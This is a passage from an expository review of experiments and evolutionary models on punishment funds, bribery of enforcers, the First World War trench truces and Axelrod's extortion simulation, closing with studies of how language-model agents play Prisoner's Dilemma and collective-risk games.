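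*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions* (Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, 2006) reports a later experiment in which 84 participants, in groups of 12, repeatedly chose between a community with sanctions and one without. Most chose the community without sanctions at first, but everyone eventually moved to the one with them, where cooperation was high. This shows that people can learn to prefer a system of punishment, but because members of that community punished one another directly, it does not show that people will pay for a common enforcer.

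Traulsen and colleagues gave players in 20 groups of five a choice between paying into a punishment fund and punishing defectors individually. Players could stay out and receive €0.40, or take part and decide whether to contribute €0.50, which the researchers multiplied by 3.1 and shared among all participants. A payment of €0.50 into the fund took €1 from every defector. Peer punishment also cost €0.50 and took €1, but players paid separately for each defector. In the last of three games, they played ten rounds without second-order punishment and then 15 with it.

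Second-order punishment made the fund much more popular. When both kinds of punishment were available, most players paid into the fund in 87.5 per cent of the last ten rounds, and peer punishment almost disappeared. When only the fund was available, most players paid into it in 83 per cent of those rounds, although with six groups this wasn't significantly different from half.

The fund was expensive, as the model predicts. Where it was the only form of punishment, average earnings fell by about a third after second-order punishment began. If everyone cooperates, each player earns €1.05 without a fund but €0.55 when they all pay into one.

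Two results did not match the model. The model predicts that peer punishment will prevail, but before second-order punishment began, players who had both options used the fund slightly more. And where only peer punishment was available, most players used it in just 27 per cent of the last ten rounds. This second result is weak evidence against the model, because people willing to punish defectors have no one to punish when nobody defects. Counting punishments therefore understates how many people are willing to punish, a problem that counting payments into a fund avoids.

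Every group also played first without second-order punishment, so experience could explain some of the later change. *The evolution of sanctioning institutions* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2015) avoided this problem by giving different groups different rules. In the experiment, 238 students played 50 rounds in 18 groups of 12 to 14. In each round, players chose between a game without punishment, one with peer punishment, one with a fund, and staying out. In nine groups the fund fined only defectors, and in the other nine it also fined non-payers.

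| | Fund fines only defectors | Fund also fines non-payers |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that settled on the fund | 0 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Groups that settled on peer punishment | 3 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Players choosing the fund in round 1 | 31% | 36% |
| Players choosing the fund in round 50 | 19% | 63% |
| Decisions to contribute to the public good | 48.9% | 88.2% |

Players in both treatments began with similar preferences, which diverged as they saw the results. Players who joined that game paid into the fund 54 times out of 1,149 when it didn't fine non-payers, and 3,155 times out of 3,174 when it did. This is the clearest experimental evidence that a fund needs second-order punishment, because the researchers varied that rule while keeping the other options the same.

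Zhang and colleagues also tested the assumption that people copy successful strategies. Players changed strategy 2,850 times, and 71 per cent of those changes were to a strategy that was earning more at the time. But the experiment encouraged copying by showing players the earnings from every strategy and giving them only 15 seconds to choose.

Peer punishment lasted better than Zhang and colleagues expected, but in theory it breaks down through slow drift, so there was little reason to expect a collapse within 50 rounds. The experiment's design also protected peer-punishers, because the fund could fine only people who had chosen to join its game. In the model, pool-punishers fine peer-punishers for not paying into the fund.

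In this experiment, players earned about as much with a second-order fund (1.46 units per round on average) as with peer punishment (1.49). In theory, peer punishment has the advantage if everyone cooperates, because players would then earn 2 units per round, compared with 1.5 with the fund. But 16 per cent of decisions in the peer-punishment game were to defect. Only 9 per cent were to punish, and players who punished earned much less than those who left it to others.

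### Choosing to punish people who do not pay

Experiments that impose second-order punishment can't show whether people would choose it. People seldom punish others for failing to punish, so there is reason to doubt that they would. Hilbe and colleagues tested whether 125 students, in groups of five, would choose second-order punishment.

Each group first played two practice blocks of ten rounds, and the second block included rounds under each type of fund. In that block, fining non-payers increased the share of players who contributed to the public good from 61.4 to 96.5 per cent. Average earnings rose from €0.63 to €0.86 per round.

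Second-order punishment lowered earnings in the earlier experiment by Traulsen and colleagues. The results probably differ because the fund was priced differently. Hilbe and colleagues made each person's tax depend on how many people paid, whereas every payer in the earlier experiment gave the full €0.50. The cost of stability therefore depends partly on how the fund is designed.

For the last 15 rounds, players chose which type of fund to have. In ten groups, each player chose again in every round and played only with those who had made the same choice. In the other 15 groups, a single majority vote at the start bound everyone for all 15 rounds.

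| | Individual choice each round | One binding vote |
|---|---|---|
| Groups initially favouring second-order punishment | 2 of 10 | 12 of 15 |
| Players under second-order punishment, all 15 rounds | 35.6% | 80.0% |
| Average earnings per round | €0.64 | €0.86 |

All ten groups in the first column had earned more with second-order punishment during practice, yet eight rejected it at first. In questionnaires, players said they had hoped everyone would play fair without it. With experience, the share choosing second-order punishment rose from 19.6 per cent in the first five rounds to 54.8 per cent in the last five.

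Hilbe and colleagues suggest two reasons why the vote worked better. It made people consider all 15 rounds at once, and it let them accept a restriction on themselves in exchange for the same restriction on others. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the vote both lasted longer and bound everyone. A third treatment, in which individuals chose once for all 15 rounds without binding anyone else, would show how much the longer commitment matters.

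A vote might also make people more willing to obey. The review *Punishment* cites experiments in which punishment was more effective when people decided on it by consensus. But players earned €0.86 both after the vote and during practice, when the researchers imposed second-order punishment. This rough comparison suggests the vote helped mainly by leading groups to choose the better institution.

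### What the experiments leave unsettled

The experiments support the model's account of how a fund lasts much better than its account of how one begins. In the model, a fund arises after defection has driven everyone out of the game. In Zhang and colleagues' groups with second-order punishment, 36 per cent of players chose the fund in the first round, and only 0.4 per cent of all decisions were to stay out. The researchers had designed the fund for these students, who already knew about taxes and police, so they didn't have to discover by trial and error that such an institution could work.

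These experiments also don't really test the claim that compulsory participation leads to defection, since Traulsen, Zhang and Hilbe and their colleagues all let players stay out. Zhang and colleagues think the fund's advantage in stability might also hold in compulsory games. People can plan, vote and expect others to pay, so they may cross a threshold that players who only copy others cannot. A direct test would offer the same fund to every group but let players stay out in only some of them.

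The comparison with peer punishment is also incomplete because Zhang and colleagues excluded retaliation and antisocial punishment, two of peer punishment's main weaknesses, and assumed an honest fund. In an experiment by Fehr and co-authors, in which groups chose their own institutions, antisocial punishment almost disappeared when judges made the decisions. People may therefore have a reason to pay for a common enforcer, if it punishes the right people, even when peer punishment would cost less.

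## What happens when the authority is corrupt, mistaken or hostile?

Most models of enforcement assume an authority that fines only defectors, takes no bribes and wants people to cooperate. Real officials make mistakes and take bribes, and some have reasons to stop people from cooperating.

### Fines on the wrong people

An authority that fines cooperators by mistake weakens its own deterrent, as in Ostrom's example of the herders. Suppose that it fines a defector with probability p and a cooperator with probability e. Defecting then raises a player's chance of a fine only by p − e, so a fine f deters a self-interested player if

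$$(p-e)f>\text{the gain from defecting}$$

In the earlier example of five players who share the pool, that gain is 0.4, and an authority that catches half of all defectors needs a fine above 0.8. If it also fines one cooperator in ten, the fine must exceed 1, and each cooperator loses 0.1 on average. The harm grows quickly as e approaches p:

| Chance of fining a cooperator | Fine needed | Average loss per cooperator | Earnings if everyone cooperates |
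|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.4 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.45 | 8.0 | 3.6 | −1.6 |

In the last row the authority achieves full cooperation, but its members would be better off with no authority and universal defection, which earns them zero. This counts the fines as lost; an authority that returned the money to the group would do less harm. When e equals p, no fine can induce cooperation.

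Wrongful fines also make up a larger share of fines as the authority succeeds in increasing cooperation. With p = 0.5 and e = 0.1, about four in five fines fall on innocent people once 95 per cent of the population cooperates, and if everyone cooperates, every fine is a mistake. This further supports Ostrom's graduated sanctions. If mistakes are independent, the authority fines a constant defector in two consecutive rounds 25 per cent of the time, but a cooperator only 1 per cent. A heavy fine reserved for repeated offences therefore falls on far fewer innocent people.

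A central institution may also make fewer mistakes than individuals. Abdallah, Sayed and colleagues (2013), in *Corruption Drives the Emergence of Civil Society*, suggest that it could combine several people's views about whom to punish, so that their errors cancel out. For example, five witnesses who are each right 70 per cent of the time reach the right majority verdict 84 per cent of the time. That would be enough for the herders, whose fine of 2 requires 75 per cent accuracy. But the witnesses have to err independently, because five who all believe the same rumour are no more accurate than one.

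### Bribes and the strength of the fund

In the model of Sigmund and colleagues, a punishment fund that also fined non-payers took over completely in the long run. Abdallah and colleagues add one strategy, the corruptor, who contributes nothing to the public good and bribes the authority to avoid the fine. The bribe is 0.35, half of what a pool-punisher pays into the fund. If four members of a group of five are pool-punishers and all five share the pool, the fifth earns 1.3 by joining them and 2.05 by bribing the authority.

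The fund can't survive this. What replaces it depends on the size of the fine that each payment into the fund adds. For a population of 100, the long-run shares in per cent are:

| | Weak fund | Strong fund | Strong fund, with hybrid punishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cooperators | 1 | 3 | under 1 |
| Defectors | 2 | 11 | under 1 |
| Non-participants | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| Pool-punishers | 1 | 35 | 1 |
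| Peer-punishers | 93 | 10 | under 1 |
| Corruptors | 1 | 19 | 1 |
| Hybrid punishers | — | — | 96 |

With a weak fund, peer-punishers dominate because they fine corruptors directly, which a bribe to the authority doesn't prevent. A lone pool-punisher can't displace them. It pays 0.7 for the fund, but each peer-punisher has only a 4 in 99 chance of being in its group. The fund's fine would have to exceed 17.3, about 25 times the payment, to cost the average peer-punisher more than 0.7.

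Above that level, the fund drives out the peer-punishers, corruptors then exploit it, and the share of players who contribute to the public good falls from 95 to 49 per cent. Bribery undermines the fund at either strength, but a very harsh fund also removes peer punishment as an alternative. In a sample simulation where players sometimes switched strategy at random, cooperation already deteriorated at a fine of 7.

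Hybrid punishers pay into the fund and also fine free-riders themselves. The fund doesn't fine them, so it can be strong without suppressing private enforcement, and contributions return to 98 per cent. Like TIT FOR TAT, they are vulnerable when nobody defects, because pool-punishers then earn the same as hybrid punishers and can spread by chance, which lets the corruptors back in. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that institutions might fine people who do nothing beyond paying their taxes, and point out that many justice systems already fine people who avoid jury service.

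Two assumptions in this model favour private enforcement. Nobody can bribe peer-punishers, and they never punish cooperators, although some participants in experiments do. The authority is also not a player in the game, so it accepts every bribe at a fixed price, whatever it might gain by refusing. Abdallah and colleagues acknowledge that once bribery is possible, a fund with second-order punishment adds little to peer punishment alone, so their model does not explain why anyone would set up such a fund.

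In *The Epidemics of Corruption*, Blanchard, Krueger and colleagues model corruption as a contagion that spreads through social networks. They argue that strongly hierarchical societies are more vulnerable to it than democracies.

### Leaders who could take bribes

In *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions*, Muthukrishna (2018) describes an experiment in which he and three colleagues let the enforcer decide whether to take a bribe. The 274 participants, all in Canada, played a public goods game in groups of four to seven. Each player had 10 points to divide in every round. In each round, one randomly chosen member was the leader and could spend a fixed tax on punishing others. In the bribery version, players could also give points to the leader, who then chose, for each player, whether to accept the payment, punish the player or do nothing. The instructions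 used neutral language.

Contributions fell by 25 per cent when players could offer bribes. Stronger leaders, whose punishments took three points per tax point instead of one, had about twice the odds of accepting a bribe. A leader kept the whole of a bribe but got back only 0.3 or 0.6 points, depending on the group, for each point in the public pool. Leaders who could punish effectively were in a good position to demand bribes instead of contributions. Where the pool returned 0.3 points, stronger leaders raised contributions when bribery was impossible and lowered them when it was possible.

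The researchers then tried two kinds of transparency. Players saw either how much the leader had contributed or everything the leader had done, including the bribes. The figures below compare contributions with those in the game without bribery, in standard deviations:

| | Return 0.3, weak leader | Return 0.3, strong leader | Return 0.6, weak leader | Return 0.6, strong leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
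| Bribery without transparency | −0.21 | −0.53 | −0.39 | −0.57 |
| Leader's contribution visible | −0.31 | −0.53 | −0.30 | −0.44 |
| All the leader's actions visible | −0.20 | −0.06 | −0.15 | −0.25 |

Full transparency removed most of the loss where the leader was strong and the pool paid poorly, and more than half where the pool paid well. With a weak leader and a poor return, it made no difference, and showing only the leader's contribution made matters worse. Muthukrishna's explanation is that transparency shows people what others do, so if leaders contribute little and can't punish effectively, players learn that contributing little is normal.

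A third remedy forced leaders to put all their points into the pool, so their earnings depended on its success. This too could backfire in the poorest setting with weak leaders, but the researchers found the results hard to interpret.

Participants who had lived in more corrupt countries were more willing to accept bribes, while those with family heritage in such countries were less willing. This suggests that people learn attitudes to bribery from the society around them, though all the participants lived in Canada.

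### Watching the enforcer

Transparency was free in this experiment, but it usually has a cost. *Social evolution leads to persistent corruption* (Lee, Iwasa and colleagues, 2019) models people who can keep an institution honest by paying to monitor it. Once the institution seems honest, they are tempted to stop paying, and corruption then breaks out and cooperation collapses.

The temptation to stop checking officials is hard to avoid, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that checking an official lowers your payoff by 0.1 but prevents a loss of 1 if the official is corrupt. Checking is worthwhile only while more than one official in ten is corrupt. If corruption drops below that level, people stop checking and officials can start taking bribes again. Vengefulness declined for much the same reason in Axelrod's norms game once there was little left to punish. Ulf Dieckmann, one of the modellers,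 concludes in a summary by the research institute IIASA (2019) that people must stay vigilant, even though it lowers their own payoff, "even when corruption levels appear to be low".

Paying enforcers properly may reduce the need for vigilance. Earlier theorists had shown that corruption can sustain cooperation, because the freedom to defect without punishment compensates enforcers for what they lose by punishing others. *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World* (Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin, 2012) finds that small payments from cooperators to punishers can destabilise a corrupt society. Punishers who also cooperate then spread, even if power remains unequal, and the society is better off. This fits the experiment in Liberia, where punishment by leaders helped only if they received a flat fee.

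Another remedy is to penalise officials who take bribes more heavily than citizens who pay them. *Bribe and Punishment* (Verma and Sengupta, 2015) studies "harassment bribes", which officials demand for services that citizens are already entitled to. In its models, unequal penalties can reduce bribery, but how much depends on how players change strategy, and changing the law may not be enough. *Bribery games on inter-dependent regular networks* (Verma, Nandi and Sengupta, 2017) also varies the size of the bribe and the cost to citizens of complaining, and finds considerably less bribery when people interact through a network than in a mixed population.

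An authority that keeps reputations poses the same problem, even if it imposes no fines. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* models an institution that publishes everyone's reputation, but notes that its analysis leaves out members of the institution who might take bribes for good reputations. A defector who bought a good reputation would receive help from everyone who trusted the published record.

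### The trench truces

Even an authority that isn't corrupt may want to stop people from cooperating. In the First World War, army commands on the Western Front spent years trying to end unofficial truces between their own soldiers and the enemy. Axelrod describes these truces in *Excerpts from The Evolution of Cooperation*, drawing on a study by the British sociologist Tony Ashworth, who used diaries, letters and memoirs from nearly all of Britain's 57 divisions.

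The war began with rapid movement and heavy losses. Once the lines settled, the same small units faced each other for long periods across 100 to 400 yards of no man's land. Shooting to kill weakened the enemy before any major battle, so in the short run it was the better choice whatever the other side did. But both sides preferred mutual restraint to mutual killing, so Axelrod treats each quiet sector as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

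Restraint started in small ways. Both sides fetched their rations after dark, and by November 1914 some units had stopped firing at that hour. Heavy rain also interrupted the fighting, which did not always resume when the weather improved. At Christmas many soldiers socialised with the enemy. The commands suppressed these open truces easily, by court-martialling several soldiers and punishing whole battalions.

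Soldiers then relied on unspoken understandings. They could have shelled the crowded supply roads behind the enemy's trenches, but the enemy would have cut off their rations in return. Snipers shot holes in cottage walls to show that they could retaliate, and soldiers often answered a serious breach with two or three shots for one. Battalions rotated about every eight days, and those leaving explained the local arrangements to those arriving. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Conspiring with the Enemy and Cooperating in Warfare*, truces lasted from a few minutes to several months.

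The commands ordered constant aggression but could not easily tell when soldiers missed on purpose. In some sectors the artillery fired at the same target at the same time every day, which looked aggressive to headquarters but let the enemy keep clear. One unit kept a coil of enemy wire and sent in a piece whenever it had to prove that it had patrolled no man's land. The penalties for a truce could be severe, but detection was too unlikely for them to deter anyone.

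Headquarters finally ended the truces by ordering raids, in which 10 to 200 men entered the enemy's trenches to kill or capture the soldiers there. A successful raid produced prisoners and a failed one produced casualties, so soldiers could not fake a raid. Headquarters also controlled the size of retaliatory raids, so the two sides could not let a quarrel die down. The British command started the raids to show its French allies that it was doing its share, and had not planned for them to end the truces.

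From the soldiers' point of view, central authority destroyed cooperation that was saving their lives. The military commands saw the truces as collusion against the war effort. The Allies expected equal losses to exhaust Germany first, so a quiet sector helped the soldiers in it but harmed the Allied strategy. Calling the authority's intervention a failure therefore means putting the soldiers' interests ahead of that strategy.

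### Was it really a Prisoner's Dilemma?

Critics have disputed Axelrod's account of why the truces lasted. The blog post *Joanne Gowa scooped me by 22 years in my criticism of Axelrod's* (2010) rejects the comparison with a Prisoner's Dilemma. One reader objected that the soldiers met repeatedly, but repetition matters only if they gained something by shooting at an enemy who held fire. If they gained nothing, restraint could last without any threat of retaliation.

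Seiyama (2018), in *How Was the Cooperative Relationship in Trench Warfare Brought about*, points out that snipers and artillery occasionally attacked and the other side retaliated, yet the violence did not escalate. Two TIT FOR TAT players would have kept retaliating in turn, and answering one shot with three should have made matters worse. Axelrod suggests that the side that started a quarrel often accepted the heavier reply, and that many shots missed. Accepting the heavier reply is closer to Generous TIT FOR TAT than to the original strategy.

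Becchetti, Salustri and Solferino (2026), in *Hierarchical Incentives and the Evolution of Local Cooperation in Wartime*, assume that soldiers who have been in contact for a long time prefer mutual restraint even to attacking a passive enemy, but would rather fight than hold their fire under attack. This makes both peace and fighting stable, and a military command can make fighting more likely by penalising restraint.

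As an example, let mutual restraint be worth 3, attacking a passive enemy 2, mutual attack 1 and holding fire under attack 0. Their equations then give the share of units that must already be holding fire for a truce to spread:

| Penalty for holding fire | Share needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 95% |
| Above 1 | No truce can last |

The limit is 1 because soldiers value restraint at 3 and attacking a passive enemy at 2. Fighting remains stable at every penalty, including zero, so a command that has destroyed a truce can stop penalising restraint without bringing the truce back.

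Becchetti and colleagues also ask when a command would want to do this. If it gains α from continued fighting, and a penalty of size x costs it hx²/2 to impose, ending a truce is worthwhile when

$$\alpha>\frac{h}{2}(R-V)^2$$

where R is the value of mutual restraint and V that of attacking a passive enemy. Doubling the soldiers' preference for restraint makes a truce four times as expensive to break. Outsiders can also protect it by reducing what commanders gain from war, for instance through sanctions, or by making enforcement more costly through independent monitors. This simple version leaves out commanders who also profit from enforcement itself, such as warlords who collect money at checkpoints. Including them makes a truce less secure.

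The model assumes that the penalty reaches every unit that holds its fire. On the Western Front, the commands couldn't enforce their orders that reliably until they found a form of aggression they could verify.

### Authority that grows from extortion

Hobbes imagined people agreeing to create an authority, and Diekmann and Przepiorka saw groups leave punishment to their strongest member. But an authority can also grow out of threats. In *A Model for the Emergence of New Political Actors*, Axelrod (1995) simulated ten actors, such as nations, arranged in a circle. Each starts with 300 to 500 units of wealth and receives 20 more each year. Three times a year, a randomly chosen actor may demand 250 units from another under threat of war, a rule Axelrod calls "pay or else".

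The target pays if paying would cost it less than fighting. In a war without allies, each side loses an amount equal to a quarter of the other's wealth, so the richer side does more damage. Suppose an actor with 500 threatens one with 400. The target would lose 125 by fighting and 250 by paying, so it fights, and the attacker loses 100. A target that can afford the full 250 pays only if its attacker has more than 1,000.

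Extortion also creates alliances. When one actor pays another, or the two fight on the same side, each becomes 10 per cent more committed to the other. When they fight on opposite sides, their commitment falls by 10 per cent. In a war, nearby actors contribute wealth to the side they are more committed to, in proportion to that commitment. An actor that has extorted payments from its neighbours can therefore use their support to threaten others further away.

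Axelrod ran the simulation five times for 1,000 years each, with very different results. He describes three of the runs in detail:

| Run | Wealthy actors | Fights | Total wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three | Frequent at first, then again in the last century | Collapsed around year 900 |
| 2 | Four | None after year 200 | Grew steadily |
| 3 | Two | Came and went | Fell moderately several times |

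The other two runs produced different combinations again. Initial wealth did not predict success, partly because wealth also attracts demands. Of the 14 actors who ended with more than 10,000, half had started below average.

In the first run, the strongest actor was only 10 per cent committed to a weaker ally when it joined that ally's war. Fighting together increased its commitment, so it contributed more to each later war. Those later wars destroyed over three-quarters of the population's wealth. Axelrod compares this with "imperial overstretch", the historian Paul Kennedy's term for great powers taking on too many commitments.

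Stable clusters of committed actors behaved much like states. Members acted together against outsiders, the strong protected the weak, and nobody fought the strongest member of their own cluster. But the strongest member also kept the others poor by collecting tribute from whichever had the most to give, which stopped most potential rivals from growing.

The model contains no public good for an authority to provide. The yearly income is the same whoever rules, tribute only transfers wealth, and wars destroy it. A cluster therefore protects its members only from demands like those its own leader makes. Axelrod presents the model as proof that a higher authority can emerge from simple local rules. Five runs are too few to show how often extortion leads to peace or to collapse, and the model does not test whether such an authority would then enforce cooperation.

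### Elections, audits and exit

Defenders of central authority can reply that these enforcers were not accountable to the people under them. The leaders in the bribery experiment were chosen by lottery for one round at a time, soldiers could not dismiss their generals, and the actors in the tribute model could not vote. Elections, audits and the freedom to leave might restrain an enforcer, but the evidence for each is mixed.

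Researchers have mostly tested elections for purposes other than curbing corruption. The experiment with elected monitors in Uganda, for example, measured cooperation, not bribery. Elected leaders can also serve a majority at everyone else's expense, as some did in the game run by Hamman and colleagues. Voters may also reject a better institution. The uncooperative groups studied by Eriksson and Strimling tended not to vote for strong punishment, although they stood to gain much more money from it than cooperative groups did.

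Audits have more direct support. Muthukrishna and his colleagues tested full transparency against real bribes, and it helped in three of their four settings. But players did not have to pay for that information or gather it themselves. Lee and colleagues include this cost in their model, where it causes monitoring to lapse.

Being able to leave doesn't make the authority honest in the model of Abdallah and colleagues, because the authority loses nothing when members leave. Players can always leave for a safe payoff, and about a fifth do when the fund is strong. Exit might work better if several authorities had to compete for members. In the experiments of Gürerk, Zhang and their colleagues, players could move between institutions, but none of the enforcers could take bribes. Researchers could combine these designs by letting players in the bribery game re-elect their leader in some groups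 and move to another leader in others.

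## Do machine agents behave as the models assume?

The evolutionary models describe players who copy higher earners, and most of the experiments so far tested people. Machine agents may not behave like either. If an agent is built on a language model, a program trained to predict text, its behaviour depends on how a developer trained the model and on the prompt, the written instructions and information the model receives before each move.

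### What the models take for granted

| Assumption in the models | Machine agents |
|---|---|
| Players copy strategies that earn more | An agent keeps its strategy until someone retrains it, replaces it or changes its prompt |
| Each player has one lasting identity | An operator can restart an agent under a new name, or run one agent under many names |
| Partners meet again and remember | An agent may exist for a single task, and remembers only what its operator stores for it |
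| Others can see what a player did | Software can record every move, but only people and agents with access to the record can see it |

The last three assumptions depend largely on whoever sets up the agents. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025), each prompt included up to 20 earlier moves of the match, so the agents could reciprocate. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the agents' names changed every round, so no agent could recognise a former partner. The chance that two agents meet again (w) and the chance that one knows the other's reputation (q) are therefore partly design choices.

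The assumption about copying is the most important of the four. Nowak's inequalities give the conditions under which selection favours cooperation, so they don't apply to agents that aren't under selection.

### What could play the part of selection

Developers train a model by adjusting it towards outputs that score well. If the score were an agent's earnings in its dealings with other agents, training would work much like selection. But in a later stage of training, developers also reward other qualities, such as helpfulness to users. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, suggest that this stage may encourage models to contribute their share even when they would earn more by not contributing. A new version of a model can also replace the old one for many users at once, whereas the Moran process changes one individual at a time.

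Operators come closer to the copying in the evolutionary models when they keep the agents that earn most and drop the others. They can also copy a successful prompt without changing the underlying language model. Suzuki and Arita (2024), in *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior*, gave an early example of selection on text by using written descriptions of personality as genes. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, describes how Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes applied selection to agents that could use reputation to decide whether to help one another. Of their three language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated most, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o.

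Later results suggest that machine agents' behaviour also depends on whether selection acts on individuals or groups. Huynh and colleagues cite 2026 work by Luis Celiktemel and co-authors, in which prompts evolved towards defection when selection acted between individuals but stayed cooperative when it acted between groups. They also cite work by Richard Willis and co-authors, in which copying high earners made larger groups behave selfishly and led to poor outcomes. Both findings fit the theory of group selection.

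### Copies of the same agent

Many machine agents are copies of the same model. If two copies with the same prompt always respond identically, they make the same move in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, so they each earn 3 points by cooperating or 1 by defecting. Cooperating is therefore better for both, even if they never meet again and have no reputations. This works like kin selection with a relatedness of 1. If an agent deals partly with copies and partly with random strangers, the share of its dealings with copies takes the place of relatedness in Hamilton's rule.

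Copies of a model are less alike in practice, because those working for different principals receive different prompts, and even the same prompt can produce different answers. Copies can also all make the same mistake at once. Selection cannot change a population of identical copies until somebody introduces a variant.

### Strategies in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (2026), Pal, Mallela and colleagues, including Nowak, worked out what each model would do in every situation, instead of only watching it play. They asked each model 50 times for its first move, and 50 times for its move after each possible result of the previous round. They used Axelrod's payoffs but called the moves L and R.

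All five models always continued to cooperate after mutual cooperation. They differed in how they treated defection:

- GPT-4o played Grim Trigger.
- Llama 3.3 70B played a version of Generous TIT FOR TAT and forgave 13 out of 50 defections after its own cooperation.
- Claude Sonnet 4 defected only when it had cooperated and its partner had not, a strategy called Forgiver.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro played a less predictable version of win-stay, lose-shift.
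- GPT-5 fell between win-stay, lose-shift and Forgiver.

In an endless match, no opponent can earn more against any of these strategies than the strategy earns against itself. With a 1 per cent chance of ending after each round (w = 0.99), this remains true only of the GPT-4o and Llama strategies. The opponent's advantage can be very small. Against Forgiver, a constant defector earns 5 points and 1 point in alternate rounds, for an expected total of 301 at w = 0.99, while a cooperator expects 300. The difference matters more at w = 0.5, where the defector expects 7.3 points and the cooperator 6.

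Claude Sonnet 4 nevertheless played Forgiver at every value of w that Pal and colleagues tested, including 0.5. GPT-5 and Gemini cooperated less when matches were expected to be shorter, as the theory predicts, but some opponents could still score higher against their strategies than those strategies scored against copies of themselves.

In matches of exactly ten rounds, four of the models cooperated throughout, while GPT-5 defected only in the last round. Defection is the best last move whatever a partner does, so incorrect beliefs about the partner can't explain why the four cooperated in that round. Their cooperation there is good for the pair, but Axelrod's theory doesn't explain it, since no future round remains to make cooperation worthwhile.

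### Tournaments with selection

Payne and Alloui-Cros entered language models in tournaments with ten standard strategies, including TIT FOR TAT and Grim Trigger. Each tournament began with two copies of every strategy, 24 players in all, and had five phases. After each phase, strategies with higher average scores gained copies. The results for the more advanced models were:

| Chance of another round (w) | Gemini 2.5 Flash: cooperative moves | Gemini: final copies | GPT-4o mini: cooperative moves | GPT-4o mini: final copies |
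|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 85% | 2 | 88% | 3 |
| 0.75 | 77% | 2 | 87% | 2 |
| 0.25 | 2% | 16 | 96% | 0 |

With Axelrod's payoffs, TIT FOR TAT is stable when w is at least 2/3, and below 1/2 even Grim Trigger cannot deter defection. The results fit these thresholds. At w = 0.25, GPT-4o mini and TIT FOR TAT died out, and only Gemini and a version of TIT FOR TAT that opens with a defection survived.

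Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that Gemini adapted when matches were likely to be shorter and that GPT-4o mini did not. Gemini's change is striking, but GPT-4o mini had few chances to adapt within a match. At w = 0.25, about three-quarters of all moves are opening moves, so GPT-4o mini's high rate of cooperation mostly reflects how it opened.

The tournaments are weaker evidence about evolution. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition once, with only four rounds of selection. They rounded the number of copies, so a strategy with two copies had to score about 12 per cent above average to gain a third, or about 13 per cent below average to lose one. No strategy gained or lost a copy in the tournament with the advanced models at w = 0.75. They call the population remarkably stable, but rounding could have hidden moderate differences in success.

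Zúñiga Bolívar ran selection many more times. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies in response to three styles of prompt. The models turned these strategies into computer code, which played matches of 1,000 rounds. Zúñiga Bolívar then used the scores in a Moran process with 12 players, and repeated it 500 times for each condition. Across the 12 combinations of model and prompt, aggressive strategies took over this often:

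| Starting population | Expected if payoffs made no difference | Aggressive takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| One-third aggressive, no mistakes | 33% | 2–27% |
| One-third aggressive, 10% of moves reversed | 33% | 14–40% |
| Two-thirds aggressive, no mistakes | 67% | 12–65% |
| Two-thirds aggressive, 10% of moves reversed | 67% | 52–77% |

Without mistakes, selection worked against aggression in every combination. Frequent mistakes removed most of aggression's disadvantage, as one would expect with strategies that retaliate. Such long matches also favour reciprocity, as they did in Axelrod's second tournament, so the results show little about agents that meet only a few times.

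Under one prompt, each model criticised and rewrote its own strategy. This improved the scores of aggressive strategies relative to cooperative ones for all four models, so refining strategies can weaken the advantage of cooperation. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, takeovers by aggressive strategies rose from 2 to 23 per cent in the evenly divided population without mistakes.

This experiment selects between attitudes that the researcher assigned. It shows how well the written strategies perform, but not how an agent would behave without an assigned attitude or whether its operator would copy a successful rival.

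### A group facing a shared loss

Huynh and colleagues tested five newer models in a game that represents the risk of climate disaster. Six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If they contribute 120 in total, they keep what they have left. Otherwise, they lose everything with probability p.

If everyone contributes an equal share of 20, each player keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each expects to keep 40(1 − p). The group therefore does better by contributing nothing when p is below one-half and by reaching the target when p is above one-half. When p is zero, players who contribute lose money and gain nothing.

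In groups of six copies, four of the five models contributed about 20 each at every positive level of risk. Four of the five also contributed when there was no risk at all. Huynh and colleagues then used more neutral wording and told the agents that only their own final cash payoff mattered. The average contributions were:

| Model | No risk, original prompt | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
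|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and a full share at high risk. Strong risk aversion could explain why Claude and Gemini contributed at 10 per cent risk, but it can't explain contributions at zero risk. Three models could usually identify the choice with the higher expected payoff, but this barely affected their contributions under the original prompt.

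People respond to the danger more clearly. In an earlier experiment with these rules, half of the human groups reached the target at 90 per cent risk, and none did at 10 per cent.

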